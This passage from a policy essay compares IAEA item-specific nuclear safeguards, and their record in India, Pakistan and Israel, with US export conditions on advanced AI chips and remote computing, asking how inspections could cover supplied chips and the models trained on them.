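Annex II uses the same threshold when a factory blends safeguarded and unsafeguarded uranium before it goes into a reactor. The whole blend stays under safeguards if the safeguarded part contributes at least 0.3 of the blend's fissionable isotopes and the blending raises their concentration in the unsafeguarded uranium. Otherwise the Agency safeguards a portion of the blend with at least as many effective kilograms and fissionable atoms as the original safeguarded uranium.

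Suppose a factory blends 100 kilograms of safeguarded uranium, enriched to 3 percent, with 900 kilograms of domestic natural uranium, at 0.7 percent. The safeguarded uranium contributes 3 of the blend's 9.3 kilograms of uranium-235, a ratio of 0.32, so all 1,000 kilograms come under safeguards. If the factory uses 1,900 kilograms of natural uranium instead, the ratio falls to 0.18, and only part of the blend needs to stay under safeguards. The original 100 kilograms counted as 0.09 effective kilograms. This second blend has so little uranium-235 per kilogram that 900 kilograms of it must stay under safeguards to match that figure.

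A blend of uranium and plutonium stays entirely under safeguards, with no calculation, until a plant separates the two elements again.

Reprocessing creates a further difficulty because the plant dissolves and mixes the fuel. Annex I offers an arrangement for a domestic plant that handles both safeguarded and unsafeguarded fuel. At first, inspectors go only to the store where the safeguarded fuel is waiting. When some of that fuel enters the rest of the plant, inspectors follow it and measure it separately if they can. If they cannot, everything in the same campaign comes under safeguards. A campaign is the period between two occasions when the operator washes nuclear material out of the equipment. At the end, the state and the Agency agree which part of the output stays under safeguards, allowing for normal losses. Inspectors leave when the plant no longer contains safeguarded material.

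### Mixed clusters

A state could likewise connect supplied chips and domestic chips in one cluster and train a model on all of them. If the chips are equally fast, and the supplier treats them like fuel in a domestic reactor, the 0.3 rule gives these results for a cluster of 20,000:

| Supplied chips | Ratio | Share of the product under safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.05 | 5% |
| 5,000 | 0.25 | 25% |
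| 5,900 | 0.295 | 29.5% |
| 6,000 | 0.30 | 100% |
| 10,000 | 0.50 | 100% |

A fair ratio would again weight the chips by speed instead of counting them. If each of 5,000 supplied chips did as much work as four domestic ones, they would provide 20,000 of the cluster's 35,000 units of computing power. The ratio would be 0.57, so the whole product would come under safeguards.

The outcome would also depend on how the agreement defined the supplied item. If it named the data centre, as a safeguards agreement names a reactor, everything trained there would be covered, even if the building held only 1,000 supplied chips. A supplier would have a good case for this definition if it provided the power equipment, the network and the chips, but not if it sold a few thousand chips to an existing data centre.

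A harder problem is that a model cannot be divided. An operator can put a quarter of a stock of plutonium in a separate store, and the Agency can seal the door. But during training, all the chips contribute to adjusting the same parameters, so no quarter of the model comes from the supplied chips alone. Sealing a quarter of the parameters would not help either, because the rest would probably not work properly without them and the state could keep a complete copy anyway.

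The agreement would have to cover the whole model or none of it. With the threshold at 0.3, a state could put 5,900 supplied chips into each of several clusters and have no obligation to the supplier for the models those chips helped to train. The uranium and plutonium rule seems a better guide, because it covers a whole blend until somebody separates the parts. Nobody can separate the contributions to a trained model, so any significant use of supplied chips would put the model under safeguards permanently. The state could still avoid this by keeping the supplied chips out of the training runs it wanted to hide.

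Campaign safeguards would suit data centres better than the ratio does. Inspectors would have access to a domestic data centre during any training run that used supplied chips, and would leave when it finished. However, they would have difficulty knowing when a run had begun and ended. A reprocessing plant takes in heavy, radioactive fuel, and inspectors can wait beside the store. A training run has no such visible sign, and the data centre's operator could alter the logs. The final step of a campaign, choosing which part of the output to safeguard, would also fail because the state could already have copied all of it.

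### How long safeguards last

INFCIRC/66 described continued safeguards on produced material as "desirable" but allowed safeguards to end when an agreement expired. A state with a fixed-term agreement could in principle have run a supplied reactor and stored the plutonium until safeguards ended.

In 1973 the IAEA Board agreed to standardise how long these agreements last. According to the IAEA study, the Board tied each agreement's length to the period in which the state uses the supplied items. It also agreed that the obligations should continue for supplied nuclear material, and for material made with supplied items, until the Agency had terminated safeguards under the usual rules. The Board paper is GOV/1621, which India's agreement refers to in its section on termination.

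The French agreement with Pakistan had no expiry date and was to remain in force until safeguards had ended on every item it covered. The reprocessing plant could come off the inventory only after the Agency determined that it was no longer usable for any relevant nuclear activity or had become practically irrecoverable.

Products needed this protection because they can far outlast the plant. A power reactor may run for 50 years, but plutonium-239 has a half-life of about 24,000 years. If the obligation had ended with the reactor, the plutonium, which is the more dangerous of the two, would have been released from safeguards.

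Chips have much shorter lives. Large cloud companies commonly write off the cost of their servers over about five or six years, and newer chips may make the old ones uneconomic before then. An agreement that lasted only as long as the state used the chips might therefore end within a decade. Models trained on the chips could remain in use after that, on domestic hardware, since a file does not wear out. A supplier that cared about the models would need to say, as the Board did in 1973, that the obligation on the product continues after the equipment is retired.

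Safeguards on a model need not be permanent. Unlike plutonium, a model loses much of its importance once anyone can download a better one. An agreement could release the model at that point, much as the Agency releases material that the state has diluted beyond use. The parties would need to agree on a test for whether one model is better than another, and the state and the supplier might disagree about the result.

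### Models trained on other models

Developers often train a new model on text generated by an older one, a technique called distillation. The new model can acquire some of the older one's abilities without a copy of its parameters. If the older model is under safeguards, the new one would count as a later generation under wording like paragraph 19's, because the state produced it using a safeguarded product. This would be true even if the state trained the new model entirely on domestic chips.

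The 0.3 rule would be hard to apply here. A new model would be covered only if at least 30 percent of its training text came from the safeguarded model. To calculate that share, inspectors would have to examine the training data of domestic developers, and a state that accepts only item-specific inspection has refused that access. Developers might not know the share themselves, because people publish text written by models, and anyone who collects text from the web will pick some of it up by accident.

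Engineers use models to write software and could use them to design chips. If safeguards applied to everything produced with a safeguarded model, they might cover a large part of a country's software within a few years. No government would agree to that, and inspectors could not check so much software.

A supplier could limit safeguards to the model's parameters, exact copies of them, and fine-tuned versions. This would leave distillation as a loophole, but inspectors would at least know what to look for. They would still depend heavily on the state to declare the copies, so the supplier would probably learn more by inspecting the training run, while the supplied chips are in use, than by trying to follow the model afterwards.

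## What item-specific safeguards have covered in India, Pakistan and Israel

In May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device containing plutonium from CIRUS, a Canadian-supplied research reactor near Mumbai. The IAEA had no right to inspect CIRUS, although its inspectors were visiting two American-built power reactors at Tarapur and a Canadian-built one in Rajasthan. Pakistan and Israel also have some imported reactors that the IAEA inspects and other nuclear plants that it does not. Both have built nuclear weapons, though Israel has never confirmed this. The IAEA has never reported that any of the three countries took safeguarded material for a weapon.

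### India's first imported reactors

Canada agreed to supply India's CIRUS reactor in 1956, a year before the IAEA was founded, and the United States sold India the heavy water for it. India promised both countries it would use their supplies only for peaceful purposes. Neither country obtained the right to inspect the reactor.

Ahmed (2017), in *India's Nuclear Exceptionalism*, gives the heat output of CIRUS as 40 megawatts. A natural-uranium reactor of this kind makes roughly 0.9 grams of plutonium for each megawatt of heat that it sustains for a day. If CIRUS ran at full power for 70 percent of the year, it would make

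40 × 365 × 0.7 × 0.9 ≈ 9,200 grams

of plutonium, or a little over 9 kilograms. The IAEA's "significant quantity" of plutonium is 8 kilograms. India built a reprocessing plant on the same site and began separating plutonium there in the mid-1960s.

India called the test peaceful and denied that it had broken its promise to Canada. The two governments had agreed to the word "peaceful" but had not settled what it meant. Canada's prime minister, Pierre Trudeau, had warned India in 1971 that Canada would treat any nuclear explosion as a breach, but India never accepted that reading.

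Inspection would have given Canada some warning, though it would not have settled that argument. Running at full power all year, CIRUS could have made about 13 kilograms of plutonium, so the INFCIRC/66 table would have allowed at most three routine inspections a year. Even three visits would probably have shown that spent fuel was going to the reprocessing plant, and inspectors would have had the right to follow the plutonium. To use the plutonium in a test, India would have had to remove it from a store that inspectors were checking or refuse them entry.

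The next supply deals were stricter. In 1963 the United States agreed to supply the two Tarapur reactors and their enriched fuel, and Canada agreed to supply the first reactor in Rajasthan. By the early 1970s the IAEA was inspecting all three. Canada withdrew after the 1974 test, before India finished a second Rajasthan reactor. India completed it with heavy water from the Soviet Union, which also required IAEA inspection.

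Meanwhile, Indian engineers had learned to build the Canadian design themselves. The first power reactors they built without a foreign supplier, at Madras, closely resembled the inspected ones in Rajasthan, but no agreement required inspections at Madras. Suppliers began to demand replication clauses only in the 1970s, when India already had the design.

### The separation plan of 2006

In 2005 India and the United States announced that they would resume civilian nuclear trade. India agreed to separate its civilian facilities from its military ones and put the civilian ones under IAEA safeguards. The next year it published a separation plan that would place 14 of its 22 power reactors, including those still being built, under safeguards by 2014.

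| Power reactors in the plan | Origin | IAEA inspection |
|---|---|---|
| Tarapur 1 and 2 | United States | Already in place |
| Rajasthan 1 and 2 | Canada, with India completing the second | Already in place |
| Kudankulam 1 and 2 | Russia | Required by the supply deal |
| Rajasthan 3 to 6, Kakrapar 1 and 2, Narora 1 and 2 | India, developed from the Canadian design | Added between 2009 and 2014 |
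| Kaiga 1 to 4, Madras 1 and 2, Tarapur 3 and 4 | India, developed from the Canadian design | None |

Six of the 14 reactors in India's plan were already under inspection, or would have been anyway, because a supplier required it. The plan added eight domestic power reactors, which no supplier could have forced India to open to inspection. India left another eight uninspected. The Tarapur site now has two inspected reactors and two uninspected ones.

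Ahmed puts the combined capacity of the eight uninspected reactors at 2,350 megawatts of electricity, which implies roughly 8,000 megawatts of heat. Operators generating electricity economically leave fuel in a reactor for longer than weapon-makers do, which yields about half a gram of plutonium per megawatt-day. At 80 percent of full output, the eight reactors would make about 1.2 tonnes of plutonium a year, more than a hundred times the output of CIRUS. This plutonium is less convenient for weapons, and India would have to reprocess a very large amount of spent fuel to obtain it.

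India also kept almost everything else that can produce weapons material outside inspection. Ahmed's list of uninspected facilities includes India's uranium enrichment plants, nearly all its reprocessing plants and Dhruva, a 100-megawatt reactor that makes plutonium for weapons. India shut down the CIRUS reactor in 2010 without ever putting it under safeguards.

The list also includes India's fast breeder reactors, which are meant to generate electricity while making more plutonium than they use. A breeder can produce very high-quality weapons plutonium in the uranium around its core. Anil Kakodkar, then head of India's Department of Atomic Energy, cited both energy security and nuclear deterrence as reasons why "the Fast Breeder Program just cannot be put on the civilian list".

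India has also set aside about 5.1 tonnes of separated plutonium from its power reactors as a "strategic" reserve, according to Ahmed. That is about 640 significant quantities of 8 kilograms each. India says it needs the plutonium to start its breeder reactors, and most estimates of its arsenal count only the higher-grade plutonium from reactors like Dhruva. Ahmed argues that Pakistan has to consider the whole stock when it plans its own forces, because nobody outside India can confirm what the rest is for. That may exaggerate what India intends to build, but it reasonably describes how a rival behaves without inspection reports.

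India explained in a 2008 submission to the IAEA why its civilian and military nuclear programmes were hard to separate. The weapons programme had grown out of research on nuclear power and was "embedded in a larger undifferentiated program". The two had shared sites, staff and materials for decades, so India had to decide case by case which facilities to call civilian.

### How an Indian facility enters and leaves inspection

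The IAEA Board approved India's new safeguards agreement in August 2008, and it came into force in May 2009 as INFCIRC/754. India's older agreements had each covered a particular supply deal, but INFCIRC/754 can cover any facility that India adds to its annex, which was empty at first. India adds a facility by notifying the IAEA, and it alone decides which of its own facilities to offer and when. Robertson and Carlson point out that India will make the same choice about each new plant as its nuclear industry expands. For imported items, however, a supplier can still make inspection a condition of the sale.

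India cannot remove a facility from the annex on its own. Inspection ends only when India and the Agency jointly determine that the facility is no longer usable for any relevant nuclear activity. However, the preamble says India may take undefined "corrective measures" if foreign fuel supplies stop. Critics worried that India could treat this as permission to end inspections.

The reprocessing plant at Tarapur, which is outside the annex, comes under inspection only during campaigns that include fuel from inspected reactors. Between those campaigns, the operator could process fuel from an uninspected reactor at Madras, and the plutonium would go into India's uninspected stock without breaching the agreement.

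Robertson and Carlson found that India's separation plan had produced three groups of facilities ("civilian safeguarded", "civilian unsafeguarded" and "military"), although most people assumed there were two. They consider the relationships between the groups far from transparent. Some civilian facilities may add to India's uninspected stock of weapons-usable material even while under the safeguards agreement, partly because of the agreement's rules on mixing and substitution.

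Robertson and Carlson's main example of a new civilian facility outside inspection is the 500-megawatt Prototype Fast Breeder Reactor, which they warned would give India a new way to produce both electricity and uninspected plutonium. In 2016 the reactor was officially due to start soon, but India did not begin loading its fuel until 2024. Robertson and Carlson want India to put the most sensitive parts of its power industry under continuous safeguards, so that inspectors would not have to leave between campaigns.

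India's eight uninspected power reactors supply electricity to the public, which most people would call a civilian use. According to Hiroshima for Peace, a website on nuclear disarmament, India's plan designates all its civilian facilities for safeguards. This is true only if "civilian" means whatever India has put on its civilian list.

A government that imported chips could likewise define "civilian" to suit itself if it chose which data centres to open to inspectors. The supplier would do better to attach inspection to the chips themselves, so that inspectors could follow them into any building, however the government classified it.

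India's additional protocol, in force since 2014, does little to close these gaps. It mainly requires India to report nuclear exports and makes it easier for IAEA staff to enter the country. Inspectors still have no right to search for a plant that India has not listed.

The annex now includes the 14 power reactors in the plan, fuel plants at Hyderabad and stores for spent fuel. The Indian government later decided to add two more Russian reactors and two larger reactors of Indian design, which would bring the total to 26 facilities. The breeders and the eight older power reactors remain outside the annex.

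### Pakistan's imported power reactors and domestic weapons plants

Pakistan's inspected facilities are easier to tell apart from its uninspected ones. Every reactor that supplies its electricity grid came from abroad, and the IAEA inspects them all.

Canada supplied Pakistan's first power reactor, the 137-megawatt KANUPP plant at Karachi, which ran from the early 1970s until 2021. China supplied the others, four at Chashma in Punjab that produce a little over 300 megawatts each and two newer ones at Karachi that produce about 1,100 megawatts each. The IAEA also inspects two research reactors near Islamabad, one from the United States and a very small one from China. Pakistan has concluded separate agreements with the IAEA as suppliers have provided new plants, rather than a single agreement like India's INFCIRC/754.

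Pakistan made its first weapons from enriched uranium. The metallurgist Abdul Qadeer Khan brought centrifuge designs back to Pakistan in the 1970s after working for a Dutch company involved in a European enrichment project. Pakistan used the designs to build an enrichment plant at Kahuta, near Islamabad, and bought many of the parts abroad. These purchases did not bring the plant under inspection, because Pakistan bought through front companies and from firms whose governments did not yet control such exports.

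Pakistan later began producing plutonium as well. It built four heavy-water reactors at Khushab, in Punjab, and started the first in 1998. None of the reactors supplies electricity, and neither they nor the plants that separate their plutonium are under safeguards.

Analysts of satellite images believe that Pakistan eventually completed a reprocessing plant at Chashma, close to the four inspected power reactors. It may be the plant that France agreed to supply in the 1970s. If Pakistan used French information to finish it, the 1976 agreement with France and the IAEA would require inspection. But the IAEA does not list the plant among the facilities under safeguards. To show that the agreement applies, France and the IAEA would need evidence of how Pakistan built the plant, which they cannot collect without access.

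Pakistan's civilian and weapons programmes therefore look more separate than India's. The difference comes from the two countries' industries rather than from Pakistan accepting stricter rules. Pakistan's industry did not build power reactors, so the country had to import them, and its suppliers required inspection. India could build reactors for both programmes at home.

### Soreq and Dimona

Israel's inspected 5-megawatt research reactor is at Soreq, south of Tel Aviv. It came from the United States and began operating in 1960.

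Israel's uninspected reactor near Dimona, in the Negev desert, is the one that matters for weapons. At its official power of 26 megawatts, it would make about 6 kilograms of plutonium a year, under the same assumptions as for CIRUS. Some outside estimates of its power are much higher. France also helped build an underground reprocessing plant beside it.

Norway sold Israel 20 tonnes of heavy water for the Dimona reactor in 1959. Israel promised to use it peacefully, and Norway had the right to inspect it. Norway's only inspection in the relevant years was in 1961, when the heavy water was still in storage and the reactor was not yet running. India had made a similar promise about the CIRUS reactor, but its suppliers had no right to inspect it.

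The United States instead sent scientists to Dimona several times between 1961 and 1969, under an understanding with Israel. Israel treated them as guests and controlled when they came and what they saw. They reported no evidence of weapons work and never found the underground plant. An IAEA inspector at a safeguarded reactor would have had the design information, the operating records and a right to return. Officials from a chip-exporting country who visited a data centre by invitation might be in much the same position as the American scientists.

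Other governments have continued to press Israel to open Dimona to inspectors. In 1988 the IAEA's General Conference requested a technical study of safeguards in the Middle East, pending Israel's acceptance of inspection at all its nuclear facilities, according to a UN background paper (2025). The Agency completed the study in 1989. Safeguards in the region first became a separate item on the conference's agenda in 1991, but the site is still closed to inspectors.

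### What the IAEA concludes each year

The IAEA publishes a conclusion for each kind of safeguards agreement. The IAEA's *Safeguards Statement for 2023* (2024) covered 189 states:

| Arrangement in 2023 | States | What the IAEA concluded had remained in peaceful activities |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensive agreement and additional protocol, evaluation complete | 74 | All nuclear material |
| Comprehensive agreement and additional protocol, evaluation continuing | 62 | Declared nuclear material |
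| Comprehensive agreement only | 45 | Declared nuclear material |
| Item-specific agreements | 3 | The material, facilities or other items under safeguards |
| Agreements with the five nuclear-weapon states in the NPT | 5 | Material under safeguards in selected facilities, except for permitted withdrawals |

For India, Israel and Pakistan, the Agency found no indication that anyone had diverted safeguarded material or misused a safeguarded facility. It based this finding on inspection results, its knowledge of each facility's design and operation, and other relevant information.

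For a state with a comprehensive agreement, the Agency also considers whether there are signs of undeclared activity, even if that state has no additional protocol. Pakistan never promised to declare the reactors at Khushab, so they do not affect the Agency's yearly conclusion. The Agency draws the same limited conclusion for India, Pakistan and Israel, even though India has an additional protocol.

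The IAEA has repeated this conclusion in almost the same words from year to year, including in *The Safeguards Implementation Report for 2019* (2020) and again for 2024.

The public can learn very little about the inspections in India, Pakistan and Israel. In 2024 the Agency carried out more than 3,000 verification activities in the field, at over 1,300 facilities and other locations, but these are totals for all 190 states where it applied safeguards that year. The full report for 2019 has an appendix with data for each state, but the Agency marked the report "for official use only".

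This secrecy follows from paragraph 14 of INFCIRC/66, which the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026) reprints. The Agency may publish summarised lists of safeguarded items if the Board agrees. To publish anything more, it also needs the consent of every state directly concerned. A neighbour may therefore learn which Indian reactors are under inspection but not how often inspectors visited them or what problems they had to resolve.

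A clean conclusion also attracts little attention. The EU's June 2026 comments on the Agency's report for 2025 discussed Iran and Ukraine at length and did not mention India, Israel or Pakistan. Iran and Ukraine have comprehensive agreements, so the Agency's inability to account for their material was serious. The uninspected material in the other three states probably matters more to the number of nuclear weapons in the world, but no item-specific agreement requires anyone to account for it.

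### Whether inspection prevented diversion

No diversion has been reported. This may be because inspectors deterred the three governments from taking safeguarded material, or because the governments had no reason to take it when they could produce their own without breaking an agreement.

Israel's record provides almost no evidence that safeguards deter diversion. Even if the Soreq reactor made plutonium as efficiently as CIRUS and ran at full power all year, it would produce only about 1.6 kilograms. Its actual output is far lower because its highly enriched fuel contains little of the uranium-238 that turns into plutonium. Diverting the fuel would have been more useful, but with Dimona running, Israel had a much better source of weapons material.

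India used plutonium from CIRUS, an uninspected reactor supplied by Canada, and left its inspected reactors alone. This is weak evidence that inspections deterred it, because India might have left the Rajasthan fuel alone even without them. The first Rajasthan reactor started up only in the early 1970s, too late to contribute much to a test in 1974. CIRUS had been running since 1960 and made plutonium better suited to weapons. When India wanted more plutonium, it built Dhruva, which began operating in 1985.

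Pakistan provides better evidence that inspection mattered. From the early 1970s until 1998, its only large source of plutonium was KANUPP, a safeguarded reactor that produced more than 400 megawatts of heat. By the early 1980s Pakistan had built a small reprocessing plant near Islamabad, but it had no uninspected reactor to supply the plant with spent fuel. As far as anyone outside Pakistan knows, it did not take the fuel from KANUPP. Instead, it spent years building the first Khushab reactor, which inspectors could not enter and which produced perhaps an eighth as much heat as KANUPP.

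This case has weaknesses too. Canada stopped supplying KANUPP in 1976, and Pakistan began to make its own fuel a few years later. Inspectors then found it harder to track the fuel because they could no longer check their counts against a foreign supplier's shipping records. In the early 1980s the IAEA told its Board that it could not adequately verify the reactor, and Pakistan took more than a year to accept additional cameras and other measures. Inspectors can be less confident about that period than about later ones. Pakistan was also making progress with enriched uranium, so it may not have needed plutonium urgently.

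The government may have been more afraid of losing American aid, or the chance to buy more reactors, than of the IAEA. That would still count as deterrence by inspection, at least in part, because a government would fear these losses only if it expected someone to discover the diversion.

The Agency's newer planning method reflects how much the value of inspecting one route to a weapon depends on the other routes open to the state. The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) describes how staff list the routes by which a state could obtain enough material for a weapon and estimate how long each would take. Routes that would take two years or less count as near-term, and those that would take five years or more count as long-term. Inspectors concentrate on the short routes and on those that involve the most sensitive material.

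By mid-2025 the Agency had applied the latest version of this method to 45 states, all with comprehensive agreements and additional protocols. The Agency will decide later whether to use it in states with item-specific agreements. The method would be of limited use there, because India and Pakistan already have short routes through plants that inspectors cannot enter, and more visits to Tarapur or Chashma would not lengthen those routes.

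Inspection of the imported reactors probably made the weapons programmes more expensive. Pakistan had to build reactors at Khushab that produced no electricity, although it already had KANUPP. For chips, the effect of inspection would depend on what other chips the importing state could use. A government with a large domestic supply would be in India's position, and could leave the inspected chips to their declared work with little disadvantage. A government whose only large cluster came from abroad would be closer to Pakistan in the 1980s. It would have to risk detection or wait until it could build or buy another cluster.

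## Conditions already attached to exported chips and remote computing

The United States already attaches conditions to many exports of advanced chips. It has offered to approve foreign data centres in advance, allowed conditional sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China, and obtained assurances from Gulf governments. In November 2026 it restricted the computing power that data centres abroad may rent to Chinese companies. These are the closest existing arrangements to item-specific safeguards on chips.

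Several of the rules depend on total processing performance (TPP), the US export-control measure of a chip's computing power. TPP is the number of operations the chip can carry out per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H200 can perform about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is

990 × 16 ≈ 15,800.

The H200 works twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, but the numbers are half as long, so its TPP is the same. Officials can use TPP to add up different kinds of chip, much as inspectors use the effective kilogram to add up different kinds of nuclear material.

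TPP does not measure memory performance, however. Nvidia's H20, a slower chip designed for the Chinese market, has a TPP of only about 2,400. But it reads its memory more than 80 percent as fast as an H200 does, which makes it far more useful for running large models than one would expect from its TPP.

### Approving a data centre in advance

In September 2024 BIS announced a "validated end user" programme for data centres. Once BIS had approved a data centre, exporters could send it chips without applying for a licence each time. The programme was open to data centres in any country for which advanced chips needed a licence, except countries under a US arms embargo. The embargoed countries, which US regulations call Country Group D:5, include China, Russia, Iran and North Korea.

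BIS published the terms in *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (Federal Register, 2024). An applicant had to describe its security arrangements, its dealings with companies on US sanctions lists, and how much computing power each intended use required. It also had to list its current and potential customers, unless the law prevented this.

BIS would also consider whether the host government had given the United States assurances about the safe and secure use of the technology. In the explanation accompanying the regulation, BIS told interested companies that their governments would need to approach the Commerce and State Departments. The regulation's list of factors for approval does not include these assurances, so their legal weight is unclear.

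An approved data centre had to report to BIS twice a year on four things:

- the chips it currently held under the programme
- when each delivery arrived and who received it
- how it was using its computing power
- who its customers were and what they were doing

The first two items resemble the accounting records that INFCIRC/66 requires, and the other two resemble operating records. Officials could compare the two kinds of record. If a data centre reported 10,000 chips but its customers' declared work needed only 6,000, they would know to ask about the other 4,000.

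The company also had to accept on-site reviews by US officials. BIS wanted these reviews to guard against diversion and misuse of computing resources, the same two breaches nuclear inspectors look for. The company could use the chips only at an approved site and move them within the country only to another of its own approved sites. It needed permission to send them abroad.

This arrangement comes closer than any other American one to inspection under INFCIRC/66, but it had no sliding scale based on the number of chips. A site with 1,000 chips and a site with 100,000 would each file two reports a year, and the frequency of visits would depend on the terms of each BIS approval letter.

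The conditions also lapsed on any chip that no longer needed a licence for export to that country, regardless of how the company had behaved. This makes sense if the chip has become too slow to matter, but a president who wanted to sell more chips could also release thousands of powerful ones from inspection by relaxing the licence requirement. Under the IAEA Board's 1973 policy, by contrast, the obligations on supplied nuclear material continue until the Agency itself terminates safeguards. Former participants in the American programme remained liable for earlier violations, and BIS could still review their old records.

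BIS expected only about ten applications. When the programme opened, the public list of validated end users contained companies approved under an older scheme for China and India, such as AMD and Intel subsidiaries in China.

In January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) introduced worldwide controls on advanced chips through its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025), the rule split the existing programme in two. A "universal" approval let companies from a list of close US partners build data centres around the world, and a "national" approval was open to companies in most other countries. In May 2025, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule.

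According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), from the law firm Morrison Foerster, the November 2026 rule removed most of the AI Diffusion Rule from the regulations. That probably returns the programme to something like its 2024 form. But there is little sign that BIS has used the programme, and the best-known recent sales, to the Gulf, went ahead under individual licences.

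### H200s for buyers in China

Until January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) presumed that it would refuse any application to sell H200s to China. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced this presumption with case-by-case review. A chip qualifies for this review if it is already on sale in the United States, its total processing performance (TPP) is below 21,000, and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes a second. TPP measures only computing throughput, and the bandwidth limit covers part of what it leaves out.

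The new treatment applies only to exports from the United States to users in China and Macau. A Chinese company that wants the same chips for its own data centre in Malaysia still faces a presumption of denial. This is odd from an inspector's point of view, since American officials could probably visit a data centre in Malaysia more easily than one in China.

The exporter makes most of the promises. It must certify that the sale will not delay any American customer's order or divert factory capacity from chips for American users. It must also show that sales to China and Macau stay within a cap, which applies separately to each product:

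TPP exported to China and Macau ≤ 0.5 × TPP shipped to customers for use in the United States

Both totals are counted from the product's American launch to the date of the application. If Nvidia had delivered 800,000 H200s to American users by then, it could export up to 400,000 to China. The cap is meant to keep China's computing power from overtaking America's. It rises whenever American customers buy more, so it does not hold China to an amount of computing power that would be safe for it to have.

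**Forbidden uses.** The exporter must confirm that the chips are not for military or military-intelligence use, or for nuclear, missile, chemical or biological weapons. Prohibited users may not have remote access either. American regulations count a country's armed forces and national police as military end users. An army therefore may not use the chips even for a translation program, which avoids one of the difficulties with the nuclear promise about "any military purpose".

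The conditions set no limit on the size of a training run. A permitted Chinese company could use its H200s to train as large a model as it could, as long as the model was not for a forbidden user or purpose. The rule is therefore a poor guide to how to verify a limit on AI development itself.

The buyer must explain how it screens customers to keep prohibited users from renting the chips. The exporter must also give BIS a list of intended remote users that are located in, or belong to companies based in, Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, Macau, North Korea, Russia or Venezuela.

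**Trained models.** The rule contains a condition on derived products. If the buyer rents out computing power, the exporter must verify that neither the buyer nor its customers will pass on the parameters of models trained on the chips to anyone not disclosed in the licence application, unless BIS agrees. The buyer and its customers also may not give a prohibited user remote access to such a model.

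Read literally, this condition would stop a customer from publishing its model for anyone to download, as many Chinese developers do. But it applies only where somebody rents out the chips, so a company that trained a model on its own H200s and offered no cloud service could publish it without breaking the condition. The condition also does not mention distillation, so a customer could apparently distil a second model on domestic chips and publish that one.

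BIS's AI Diffusion Rule included a broader control, which would have required licences to export the unpublished parameters of certain advanced models. BIS never enforced this control, and Morrison Foerster lists it among the provisions that the November 2026 rule removed.

**Testing.** An independent laboratory must test every shipment in the United States before export. The laboratory must be headquartered in the United States and have no financial interest in the sale. It may choose a representative sample rather than test every chip. It confirms that the chips' TPP, memory and connections to other chips do not exceed the figures in the application.

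This test resembles an initial inspection at a reactor, but no routine inspections follow it. The laboratory's work ends before the chips leave the country, and the rule gives American officials no right to enter a Chinese data centre afterwards. BIS says only that it will routinely confirm relevant parts of the certifications by "any methods it deems appropriate".

BIS expected the change to bring in about 100 more licence applications a year. Officials could examine that many carefully, but they would have to rely on the exporter for most of what they knew about the buyer. The exporter relies on the buyer to describe its customer screening and list its remote users. Inspections under INFCIRC/66 also begin with information from the inspected party, but inspectors can check it against the plant.

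### Assurances from governments

The deals with the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia involve governments more directly. In 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, an Abu Dhabi technology company. In what Microsoft described as a binding agreement, the two companies gave the American and Emirati governments assurances about the secure use of AI. In May 2025 the two governments announced plans for a very large AI campus in Abu Dhabi. The Emirates promised to bring its national security regulations closer to America's, including strong protections against the diversion of American technology.

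In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42 and Humain, a Saudi state-owned AI company, to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips. Both companies had to meet security and reporting requirements. The United States and Saudi Arabia also signed an AI agreement that month, which the White House said would protect American technology from foreign influence.

A government's assurance is closer to the INFCIRC/66 promise than a company's certificate is. A government can change its customs rules, prosecute a smuggler and admit foreign officials, none of which a data-centre operator can do. But the public announcements of these two governments' assurances do not specify how often American officials may visit the data centres, what they may examine, or what happens if the two sides disagree.

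The Gulf assurances also serve a different purpose from nuclear safeguards, which check the recipient's own conduct. The published Gulf terms mainly protect American chips from third parties, above all China. They do not seem to restrict how large a model the Emirates or Saudi Arabia may train. They are less like safeguards than like the other conditions nuclear suppliers set, which ask buyers to guard material against theft and to get consent before passing it on.

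A draft American rule of March 2026 would have made assurances a more regular part of chip exports. It provided for government assurances for up to 100,000 chips, and for possible visits by officials to installations of up to 200,000. Larger sites would have faced stronger checks, roughly as under the sliding scale in INFCIRC/66. The administration withdrew the draft on 13 March, so terms are still negotiated individually.

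### Renting chips in another country

A Chinese company can use chips remotely without importing them. BIS advised in 2009 and reaffirmed in 2014 that providing computing power over a network was not subject to export regulations, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

CM Trade Law's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains that BIS required exporters to get a licence before sending advanced chips to a Chinese-headquartered company anywhere outside the United States. But a Malaysian company could import the chips for its own data centre and rent them to the same Chinese company.

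A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 closes part of this gap. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to export or transfer advanced chips when the sender knows they will go into a data centre that gives certain foreign companies a significant volume of computing power. These are companies headquartered, or with an ultimate parent headquartered, in Macau or a Country Group D:5 country. American export law counts awareness of a high probability as knowledge, so a seller cannot avoid the rule by declining to ask obvious questions.

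The rule refers to "SI semiconductors" and "SI models" because an executive order told agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence". The terms mean advanced AI chips and models, and "SI" does not imply that a model is more intelligent than people.

The rule regulates the chips and treats certain rentals of computing power as uses of the chips that require a licence, without redefining rental as an export. The obligation depends on the supplied item, so the rule resembles item-specific safeguards more closely than a general law on cloud computing would.

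#### The threshold

Morrison Foerster gives the threshold as 12 million TPP in total. For H200s, this works out as

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips.

At the chip speed used in earlier examples, 760 chips would need more than four years to perform the 4 × 10²⁵ operations of a very large training run from 2024. The threshold therefore covers data centres much too small to complete such a run in a reasonable time. It is also far below the Gulf sales, since 35,000 GB300s would have about 46 times the threshold's computing power even if each were no faster than an H200.

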